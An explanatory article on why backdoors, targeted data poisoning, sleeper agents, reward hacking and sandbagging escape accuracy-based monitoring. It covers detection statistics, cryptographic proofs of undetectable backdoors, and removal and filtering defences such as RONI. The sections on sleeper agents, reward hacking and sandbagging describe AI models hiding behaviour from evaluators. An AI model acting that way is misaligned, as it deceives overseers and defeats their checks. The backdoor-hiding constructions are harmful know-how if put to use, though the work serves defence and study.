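# Why attacks that keep task accuracy intact are harder to catch than those that break it

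## Two kinds of failure and what performance monitoring sees

A spam filter that learns from examples can fail in two ways. It may start blocking most ordinary mail, or it may keep sorting mail as before but let through every message from one particular sender, whatever the message contains. The filter's owner will notice the first fault within a morning but may never notice the second, because the share of mail sorted correctly, which is the figure most owners watch, hardly changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an attempt to cause the second kind of fault. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, hoping to corrupt what its filter learned so that later malicious mail would pass undetected.

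The same division applies to AI systems, from image classifiers to the large language models behind chatbots. Some failures lower the scores that operators watch, and others leave them unchanged or raise them.

### Training, testing and monitoring

To build a modern spam filter, a developer collects messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A good match on these training examples proves little about how the model will do on new messages, since a flexible enough model will fit even random noise. The developer therefore keeps some labelled messages out of training. They use one portion, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model, and another, the test set, only at the end, to measure the performance they report.

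That figure is an estimate. What the developer would like to know is the average error on all future inputs, which the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, writes as

$$\text{Generalization error} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[L(y, f(x))]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the right answer, $f(x)$ the model's answer, $L$ the penalty for a mismatch, and $p(x,y)$ the distribution of future cases. Nobody has access to that distribution, so the developer averages the penalty over the test items instead. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, one minus this average is the task accuracy, the share of ordinary test items the system gets right. The estimate is unbiased as long as the test items come from the same distribution as future cases. The Edinburgh notes describe this as a big assumption that is usually wrong, because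 the world changes.

A score can also be suspiciously high. In a teaching example from Google, a spam model reaches 99% precision (nearly everything it flags as spam really is spam) on both its training set and its test set. Duplicates of some training emails were in the test set, so the test partly measured memorization. The only warning sign in the score was that it was higher than anyone had reason to expect.

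After release, the operator loses most of the labels, since no one marks each incoming message as correctly or incorrectly sorted, and has to rely on complaints, user ratings, error rates and occasional re-testing. Performance monitoring means watching such measures, before or after release, for unexpected changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study based on three workshops and a literature review, divides the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Security monitoring, which looks for ways the system is open to attack and misuse, is a separate category with its own difficulties. An operator can monitor functionality diligently and still learn almost nothing about security.

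The spam filter that blocks ordinary mail has a performance-degrading failure, which lowers scores on ordinary inputs. The one with a favoured sender has a performance-preserving failure, which leaves those scores unchanged or higher. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day, half of them legitimate, and five pieces of spam come from the favoured sender. Letting all five through lowers accuracy by 0.05 of a percentage point, which is less than it would vary by chance from day to day, whereas blocking half of the legitimate mail lowers it by 25 points.

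### Integrity, availability and the breadth of the damage

Computer security researchers had terms for these two kinds of failure before deep learning became dominant. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is the attacker's influence. A causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack only exploits weaknesses the model already has. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the system, as when spam reaches the inbox (a false negative), while an availability attack makes the system reject something legitimate (a false positive). The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on a single message to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of them. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack, though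 Barreno et al. regard each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum.

This independence means that an availability attack can be very narrow. Barreno and colleagues describe a business owner who wants a competitor's spam filter to discard customers' emailed orders. They built one attack aimed at a single chosen message and another that blocks mail indiscriminately, and tested both on SpamBayes, a real spam filter. Their scheme classes both as availability attacks because both make the filter reject good mail, but only the indiscriminate one substantially lowers the filter's overall accuracy.

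Data poisoning is the planting of examples in training data to change what a model learns. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues separate these attacks largely by how much of the model's behaviour they disturb. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all samples. Targeted poisoning changes its answer on a small number of chosen samples. Backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify any sample that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. They write that availability poisoning is "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics", because it causes a large drop in measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real spam, or real attacks, that the system catches). They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

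A reader who carries the 2010 meaning of "availability" into the NIST sentence will get it wrong. The two schemes file the same faults under different headings:

| What the poisoned system does | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter blocks most ordinary mail | Availability, indiscriminate | Availability poisoning | Falls sharply |
| Spam filter blocks one chosen message | Availability, targeted | Targeted poisoning, an integrity violation | Hardly moves |
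| Spam filter passes one chosen piece of spam | Integrity, targeted | Targeted poisoning, an integrity violation | Hardly moves |
| Intrusion detector misses real attacks | Integrity, indiscriminate | Availability poisoning | Depends on how many attacks are among the test items |

The last row comes from an example in the NIST taxonomy, in which an attacker poisons a detector for industrial control systems so that real attacks go unnoticed. The older scheme classes this as an integrity violation. The choice of score matters here because, if one test item in a thousand is an attack, a detector that misses every attack has zero recall but can still score 99.9% on accuracy.

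A score drops according to how many of the items it averages over now come out wrong, regardless of the direction of the error or the seriousness of the harm. A filter's score drops by the same amount whether it loses one newsletter or admits one message carrying ransomware. Barreno and colleagues remark that users who notice a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, and that if they do not notice, "the risks can be even greater".

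### Four failures and their effect on the score

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on image classifiers, including one that identified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. In the paper's scenario, the victim pays someone else to train the network and accepts it only if it reaches a set accuracy on private validation data, so the attack fails if accuracy drops too far. The paper contrasts this with an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues, which poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify a whole class of inputs 99% of the time. A validation set would probably have exposed that attack. Researchers therefore report two numbers for a backdoored model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines them as clean accuracy, measured on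 inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. The operator normally has only the clean accuracy, which the backdoor leaves unchanged.

Sleeper agents apply the same idea to language models. A sleeper agent behaves well until some condition is met, such as a phrase appearing in the prompt, and then acts harmfully. Hubinger and colleagues trained such models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour in their experiments could persist through standard safety training. Ordinary test questions do not meet the condition, so here too the score is unchanged.

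Reward hacking can happen without an attacker. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it on a proxy reward that comes from human ratings or automatic checks, and the model may find ways to earn that reward without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the outcome "rarely looks like total task collapse", since the model learns to look good under evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists forms of reward hacking that include exploiting test cases the model can see and manipulating the environment in which its work runs, both of which raise the score.

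Sandbagging is performing below one's real ability on an evaluation to keep that ability hidden. It doesn't fit neatly into the division between preserving and degrading performance, because it lowers the score, but the evaluator doesn't know what the score should have been. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on tests for dangerous abilities, which developers use to decide what safeguards a model needs. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

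### Two senses of "harder to catch"

The claim that performance-preserving failures don't show up in performance scores is easy to confuse with the separate claim that they are hard to find by any method.

The first is very nearly true by definition. If a failure belongs to the class because it leaves the scores intact, the scores will not reveal it, and an experiment that "confirms" this mostly confirms that the researchers built the failure they meant to build. Experiments can show that such failures are possible, how easily someone can produce them, and whether they arise without anyone intending it. The claim is not entirely true by definition because a score measures performance on a particular set of items, and a failure can preserve one score while degrading another. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) plots two reasoning tasks on which a model's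 training accuracy climbs steeply while its accuracy on separate test items stagnates or fluctuates. Someone who saw only the training accuracy would think the model was succeeding. The test accuracy, which is also a performance score, reveals the failure but is unavailable during training. "Invisible to scores" should therefore mean invisible to the scores someone was watching.

The second claim, that these attacks are hard to find by any means, is empirical, and an unchanged accuracy score is no evidence for it. A fault that never affects accuracy might still be obvious to someone who reads the training data, examines the weights or reconstructs the trigger. The largest organised attempt to find out, at least for backdoors, is probably TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*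 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results. Searching the weights for statistical anomalies was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference models were available for comparison, but it was considerably less effective on large models. Reconstructing the trigger took much more computation and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitive rounds. The report describes detection in large language models as unsolved, since possible triggers include abstract concepts and the context of a conversation. On this evidence, the claim looks too strong for small image classifiers and about right for large language models.

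Some of what these searches find was never planted. Models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and Reese and colleagues found that an attacker could potentially exploit these "natural trojans" much like deliberate ones. Searching harder therefore brings more false alarms about sabotage, although some of those alarms point to real defects. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model is clean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its faults, frequently miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited.

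To show that performance-preserving failures are harder to find in the second sense, one would have to test how easily people find performance-degrading failures by the same remaining methods, without the scores. This comparison gets less attention. There is some reason to expect a difference. Vassilev and colleagues note that simple degrading attacks, which mislabel training examples, may need a large percentage of poisoned samples, and that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. But broad damage does not always take much poisoned data. Relatively few attack emails were enough to degrade SpamBayes badly, and an inspector with only the training mail and no accuracy figure might have had a hard time finding them too.

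## What mathematics says an accuracy test can and cannot show

An accuracy test can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger turns up among the test items. Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ of inputs. Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for the model's clean accuracy and $A_{\text{trig}}$ for its accuracy on inputs that contain the trigger. On average, a tester will then measure

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trig}}$$

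If a fraction $q of inputs contain the trigger, the backdoor lowers overall accuracy by $q(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{trig}})$, which is at most $q$. A test of $n$ randomly chosen items includes the trigger at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$.

Measured accuracy also varies by chance from one sample to the next. The standard error, $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, is the usual measure of this variation. With 10,000 test items and an accuracy of 90%, it is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 percentage points. A crude poisoning attack that lowers accuracy by 3 points moves the score by ten standard errors, too many to attribute to chance. A trigger that occurs in one input in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the 10,000 items, and when it does appear, it is almost always in a single item. One extra wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 points, a thirtieth of the standard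 error.

Testing more items helps little unless the test is enormous. To have a 95% chance of including this trigger at least once, the tester needs about $3/q$ items, or three million. A model with 90% accuracy gets about 300,000 of those wrong anyway, and the tester cannot tell which errors the attacker caused. Detecting the backdoor from the score takes far more items, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of $n$. Even if the model gets every triggered input wrong and the tester knows a clean model's exact score, the test needs about 440 billion items for the drop in accuracy to reach two standard errors.

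A backdoor is easier to detect when its trigger is common. On the 10,000-item test, two standard errors is 0.6 of a percentage point. A backdoor that always produces a wrong answer lowers accuracy by that much if its trigger appears in about one input in 150. But attackers choose the trigger, so they can choose one that appears far less often. For example, almost no ordinary stop signs carry the sticker that fooled the BadNets classifier.

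These calculations assume the tester draws items at random, as an accuracy test does. A suspicious tester could look for odd inputs instead, but whether that helps depends on how the attacker built the backdoor.

### What a pass is worth

Someone who buys a model and tests it wants to know how likely it is that the model is compromised, given that it passed. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(\text{compromised}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)c}$$

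Here $\pi$ is the probability, before testing, that the model is compromised, $s$ is the share of compromised models that pass, and $c$ is the share of clean models that pass.

Suppose that one model in a hundred is compromised and that 95% of clean models reach the required accuracy. If the compromise wrecks accuracy, perhaps only 5% of compromised models pass, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is compromised from 1% to about 0.05%. If the compromise is a backdoor and 94% of compromised models pass, a pass lowers that probability only to 0.99%. A failed test is nearly as uninformative for the backdoor, raising the probability to 1.2%, compared with 16% for the compromise that wrecks accuracy.

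The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the value of a pass depends entirely on the ratio $s/c$. Making the test stricter does not help unless it changes that ratio. If half of clean models and half of backdoored models pass, the buyer learns nothing from a pass. A second accuracy test adds little, because a model that passes one will usually pass the next, whether or not it has a backdoor. The buyer needs a test on which backdoored and clean models behave differently, and such a test does not always exist.

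### When a model has room for a backdoor

An attacker can make a trigger as rare as they like, but they can't always get a model to learn the rare exception without disturbing its ordinary behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when they can. In its setting, every input belongs to one of two classes, and the learner picks from a fixed family any classifier that makes no errors on the training data. One member of the family, $h^*$, labels everything correctly. The attacker can only add training examples. They take examples of one class, add a trigger that does not change their true class, label them as the other class and add them to the training set. The attack succeeds if the resulting classifier labels ordinary inputs accurately and almost always gives triggered ones the attacker's label.

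Whether this is possible depends on a quantity that Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. Take $k$ sets of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, none of them empty and no two overlapping. The family can memorize these sets on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of assigning a label $b_i$ to each set, it contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ that gives the label $b_i$ to everything in $X_i$ and also satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

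where $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. Roughly, it counts how many arbitrary facts about inputs that never come up the classifier can store alongside its real job. The equation is the no-cost condition. A classifier that meets it agrees with the correct one on ordinary inputs with probability 1, so no random test set of any size will separate the two.

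Manoj and Blum prove that spare capacity is both sufficient and necessary. If the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the attacker's available triggers can produce, then some trigger gives a successful attack with high probability. The number of poisoned examples required is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) is a standard measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The formula does not include the size of the clean training set, so a fixed number of poisoned examples still works as the clean data grow, even though their share of the total shrinks towards zero. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ different backdoors at once. If the capacity is zero,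 no attack of this kind can succeed.

For example, a spam filter might compute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two features of each email and let the message through if the total is positive. The first feature, $x_1$, summarises the wording and runs from −5 to −1 for spam and from 1 to 5 for legitimate mail. The second, $x_2$, counts an odd character that never occurs in ordinary mail, so it is always 0 there. With $w_1 = 1$, the filter classifies all ordinary mail correctly, whatever the value of $w_2$. If poisoned examples push $w_2$ up to 10, a spammer can get any message through by adding one odd character, since even the most blatant spam then scores $-5 + 10 = 5$. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier with $d$ features has a capacity of at least $d - s$ when the data occupy only $s$ dimensions, which in this example is $2 - 1 = 1$.

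If ordinary mail includes every combination of the two features, even borderline cases, any weight on $x_2$ would misclassify some of that mail, and the capacity falls to zero. More flexible families of classifiers can still have spare capacity, because they can make exceptions for isolated points. Large neural networks have far more adjustable weights than most tasks seem to need, which suggests plenty of room for backdoors, although the paper's worked examples concern much simpler classifiers. The impossibility result rules out only backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged, so it doesn't apply to an attacker willing to lose a little accuracy.

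Manoj and Blum also identify a score that does change when data is poisoned. A learner who knows which triggers an attacker might use can train to minimize worst-case error, which counts an example as wrong if any of those triggers would flip the classifier's answer. With enough data and enough poisoned examples, the learner either gets a classifier that resists the backdoor or finds that the worst-case error stays high, which is a reason to reject the data. In a trial on images of handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned examples. But the learner has to know the range of possible triggers beforehand, and attackers usually keep that secret.

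Real data seldom have a completely empty direction, and real learners make mistakes. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. Their attacker shifts a fraction $\rho$ of the training inputs by a fixed vector $\eta$, the trigger, and relabels them. They call the attack successful if the poisoned model's expected error, on both ordinary and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast as a clean model's error when the training set grows. This is looser than Manoj and Blum's condition, since it allows the poisoned model's error to be larger by a constant factor.

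For triggers that are long enough relative to the gap between the two classes, they bound the poisoned model's expected error on clean inputs:

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho}\,r_{\text{mix}} + \frac{C}{(1-\rho)^{\alpha}}\left[\max_{i=0,1} h_i\!\left(\frac{\|\eta\|}{4}\right)\right]^{\alpha}$$

The term $r_{\text{mix}}$ is the ordinary learning error on the mixed training data, and it usually shrinks as the data grow. The function $h_i$ gives the share of ordinary inputs in class $i$ that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of their class, measured along the trigger's direction. The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the error measure. The second term therefore measures how much ordinary and poisoned inputs overlap. When ordinary inputs spread as far along the trigger's direction as the trigger itself, poisoned examples land among ordinary ones with contradictory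 labels, so the model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs.

The most effective trigger pushes inputs in the direction where ordinary data vary least. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's length has to grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ with the number of training examples $n$. Going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million makes the required trigger only about 1.4 times as long. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, as with the odd character in the spam filter, a trigger of any length works, however faint. Wang and colleagues offer this as the explanation for why triggers that people cannot see can succeed.

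Making a trigger harder for people to see can thus make the attack easier to catch with an accuracy test. When Wang and colleagues planted small square triggers in a digit classifier, it scored 82% on clean images after training with the faintest square and 99% after training with the brightest. An attacker who needs an invisible trigger may have to accept lower accuracy unless the data leave a direction unused. Wang and colleagues also leave open how small the poisoned share $\rho$ can be before the attack fails. Manoj and Blum could settle this only for a learner that fits its training data perfectly.

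### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A company that trains the whole model has much more freedom than an attacker who can only add training data and depends on what the learner does with it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. Random spot checks will miss this, for the reasons already given, so the bank needs to know whether a cleverer check would do better.

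To answer that, Goldwasser and colleagues needed a definition of "undetectable". Let $h$ be a classifier from an honest training procedure and $\tilde{h}$ one from a malicious procedure that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input into a nearby one that gets a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that runs in a feasible amount of time,

$$\left|\Pr[T(h)=\text{pass}] - \Pr[T(\tilde{h})=\text{pass}]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

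"Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, and "negligible" means smaller than one over any such power once the problem is large enough. The two probabilities are the pass rates $c$ and $s$ in Bayes' rule. If the inequality holds, the ratio $s/c$ is very close to 1 for any feasible test, of accuracy or anything else, with a reasonable pass rate, so a pass leaves the bank's estimate of the risk practically unchanged.

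The strength of the claim depends on what the tester can see. In the weakest version that Goldwasser and colleagues define, statistic-access undetectability, the tester sees only averages, such as the expected error, as does someone who relies on performance monitoring. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can submit any inputs and see the answers. Under white-box undetectability, the tester receives the complete model, including its weights, and still cannot tell whether it has a backdoor.

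Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from black-box testers. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered classifier checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, which is almost always the case, it answers exactly as the original would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so searching for unusual inputs helps the bank no more than random sampling does.

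In a simpler version from the same paper, the classifier checks for a secret pattern of $m$ bits instead of a signature. A given input matches the pattern by chance with probability $2^{-m}$, so with 100 bits $q$ is about $8\times10^{-31}$, far too small for sampling to detect. But anyone who learns the pattern can reuse it on any input. The signature prevents this, because even someone who has seen many signed inputs can't sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

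The signature result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers regard this as a minimal assumption. But the guarantee covers only black-box testers. A bank with access to the network's weights might notice components for checking signatures, which a loan classifier doesn't need.

The white-box result covers fewer models. It concerns an older method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

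$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The method draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The malicious company trains these weights correctly on the bank's own data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers. Its draws look like ordinary bell-curve noise but contain a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine, and so flips the classifier's decision.

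Detecting the rhythm without knowing the direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding short vectors in a lattice seems infeasible even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to resist those computers depends on this. A similar construction for one-layer networks that use ReLUs, another common kind of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data.

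In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that scales much better than cryptographers had thought possible for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and treats this as meaningful evidence for their security. The 2022 backdoor relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, which lack this extra structure, so the new algorithm does not appear to help anyone find it.

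Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can detect the lattice-based backdoor, but they did not prove that its owner gains anything from it. Neural networks often have natural weak spots, known as adversarial examples, where a small change to the input flips the answer, and anyone can look for them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for this construction an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes at least as effective as the ones the key provides. The bank still cannot tell whether its classifier is backdoored, but the key gives the company less of an advantage than it first appeared to.

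### Obfuscated, deep and language models

The 2022 paper left open whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from white-box testers in more general models. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, gave a conditional yes. They assume that honest companies scramble their models before releasing them, to protect trade secrets or training data. The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but becomes unintelligible. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no feasible test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

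A backdoored model does not behave identically to a clean one, so the property does not apply directly. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short secret seed into a number twice as long that looks random. The backdoor activates only if the generator turns part of the input into a particular number stored in the model. Suppose the stored number were truly random instead. With $\lambda$-bit seeds, there are $2^{\lambda}$ seeds but $2^{2\lambda}$ possible numbers, so the chance that any seed produces the stored number is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. Almost certainly, no input could then activate the backdoor, and the model would behave exactly like a clean one. The property would then apply, so no feasible test could tell the scrambled version of this model from a scrambled clean one. No feasible test can tell the truly random number from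 the pseudorandom one either, so the working backdoor is also undetectable.

This works for any training procedure followed by obfuscation, and adding digital signatures makes the backdoor non-replicable. Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a key, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker can conceal a message inside an innocent-looking prompt, for instance in a pattern of spelling mistakes. The released model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden message switches between them. The researchers do not build the concealment method, and they leave non-replicability for language models to later work.

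They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Obfuscation of this kind is still far too slow to use, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also points out. A tester cannot tell a scrambled backdoored model from a scrambled clean one. But if honest suppliers release ordinary, unscrambled networks, a scrambled one is suspicious in itself, and a buyer could refuse it.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction that works for networks with many layers and doesn't need obfuscation. Their guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. They show that a malicious training procedure can produce models whose overall distribution, weights included, lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the distribution that honest training produces. Any test's pass rates for the two therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If honest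 training yields a classifier with 99% accuracy, the backdoored one has at least 99% minus $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point and 95% of clean models pass a test, at least 94% of backdoored models pass it too. The Bayes calculation above uses these pass rates.

The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$, its later layers must neither stretch nor squash differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The distance $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, reducing $\varepsilon$ to one percentage point takes ten-thousandfold compression, which is a lot for a practical network.

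Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets the trainer change any input a great deal while barely changing the model's output, by adding a secret vector to the input. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, the model's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary ankle boots. Such pairs could help someone who wants a system to mistake one thing for another. Finding such a pair without the secret is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices.

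A tester with unlimited computing power could find a vector of this sort by brute force, but that would not prove the network was trained maliciously, because honestly trained networks of the same design also contain such vectors. In this case, the compromise lies in the malicious trainer's knowledge of one such vector, and there may be nothing wrong with the weights for an inspector to find.

The results differ in which models they cover, which testers they defeat and what they take for granted:

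| Result | Models covered | Testers who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Feasible tests using inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Feasible tests using all the weights | Lattice problems, or finding hidden sparse patterns, are hard |
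| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network released after obfuscation | Feasible tests using all the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; for language models, also a way to hide messages in prompts |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other limits | Any test, up to a small error $\varepsilon$ | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the trainer's advantage |

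### How far the proofs reach, and removal without detection

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorem supports this for testers who can only query a model. For testers who hold the weights, their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* explains why that setting is special. The weights come from a known random distribution, which gives a precise standard for what a clean model looks like, and the construction does not have to survive passing through further layers. No theorem in the table covers the large language models that companies release today, trained in the usual way and not obfuscated.

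These are also existence proofs, which show that a sufficiently careful attacker could defeat every feasible test. The attacker a buyer meets may have been less careful. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning are probably detectable in principle, because existing methods look for statistical traces that poisoned examples leave inside a model. The theorems are compatible with mixed results like those of the TrojAI programme because they don't establish how often a search of the weights will succeed against ordinary attacks. But they do rule out a general-purpose detector that works on every backdoored model in the families they cover.

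A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. In the random-features construction, the company cheats only in its choice of random numbers. If the bank supplies those numbers and demands a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, this backdoor becomes impossible. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training does. They suit a supplier that only rents out computers, because a bank that is also paying for expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

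Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a less demanding defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This disables any backdoor that depends on a change much smaller than the noise, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and enough noise makes the classifier useless even on clean inputs.

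*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, treats removal as a problem of its own. It compares removal to handwashing, which gets rid of germs without anyone having to see them. It also points out a further weakness in adding noise near a suspicious input: an attacker who targets that input can corrupt the model's answers throughout its neighbourhood without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The paper's own methods query the model outside that neighbourhood.

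The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and the user needs $x + y$. The user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two answers, which cancels out $u$. Each question looks random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result gives the right answer almost every time. An attacker who had corrupted one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never asks for it directly.

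Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the true answers come close to following certain simple rules, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Loan defaults and the contents of photographs may not follow any such rule. The method is also only worth using if it takes fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. Where it applies, the buyer doesn't need to trust the supplier or have access to the weights. The model must be right on most ordinary inputs, which the buyer can check with an accuracy test.

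## One defence tested against both kinds of attack

Researchers seldom test the same defence against both kinds of attack, so most claims that one kind is harder to catch rest on results from different systems. Two experiments on the spam filter SpamBayes are exceptions. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the same defence against both the indiscriminate attack and the one aimed at a single message. Barreno and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2010.

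### Two attacks on one filter

SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail (ham). It combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message and labels the message ham, spam or unsure. An organisation that regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail also trains it on whatever an attacker sends. In both attacks, the filter correctly learns the attacker's messages as spam. The attacks do damage because this training also raises the spam scores of the ordinary words in those messages.

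The dictionary attack packs its messages with as many words as possible. One version used 98,568 words from the Aspell English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. Nelson and colleagues also simulated an "optimal" version that covers every word the victim's mail might contain. The focused attack uses only words that the attacker expects in one future email. They imagine a contractor who wants the victim to miss a rival's bid, and so sends the victim spam full of the names of the rival's company, products and staff.

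Nelson and colleagues treat these as one attack made with different amounts of knowledge. The attacker wants to raise the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate email, and adding a word to the attack message never lowers that score. An attacker who knows nothing about the email should therefore include every word, while one who knows its exact contents needs only the words in it. Both attacks reach the same filter by the same route and do the same kind of harm, but the dictionary attack affects far more mail.

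### Reject on negative impact

The defence, "reject on negative impact" or RONI, drops any training message that makes the filter noticeably less accurate. (NIST's taxonomy spells the acronym out as "Region of Non-Interest", but describes the same method.) In the 2010 version, the defender starts with about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and takes these steps:

1. Set aside 50 messages for calibration. From the rest, draw three pairs of samples, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages.
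2. Train one filter on each training sample and another on the same sample plus the new message.
3. Run both filters on the quiz messages and record how the new message changes the number of ham and spam messages labelled correctly, averaged over the three pairs.
4. Do the same for each calibration message, to see how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the new message if its effect on either ham or spam is more than three standard deviations worse than the median calibration message's.

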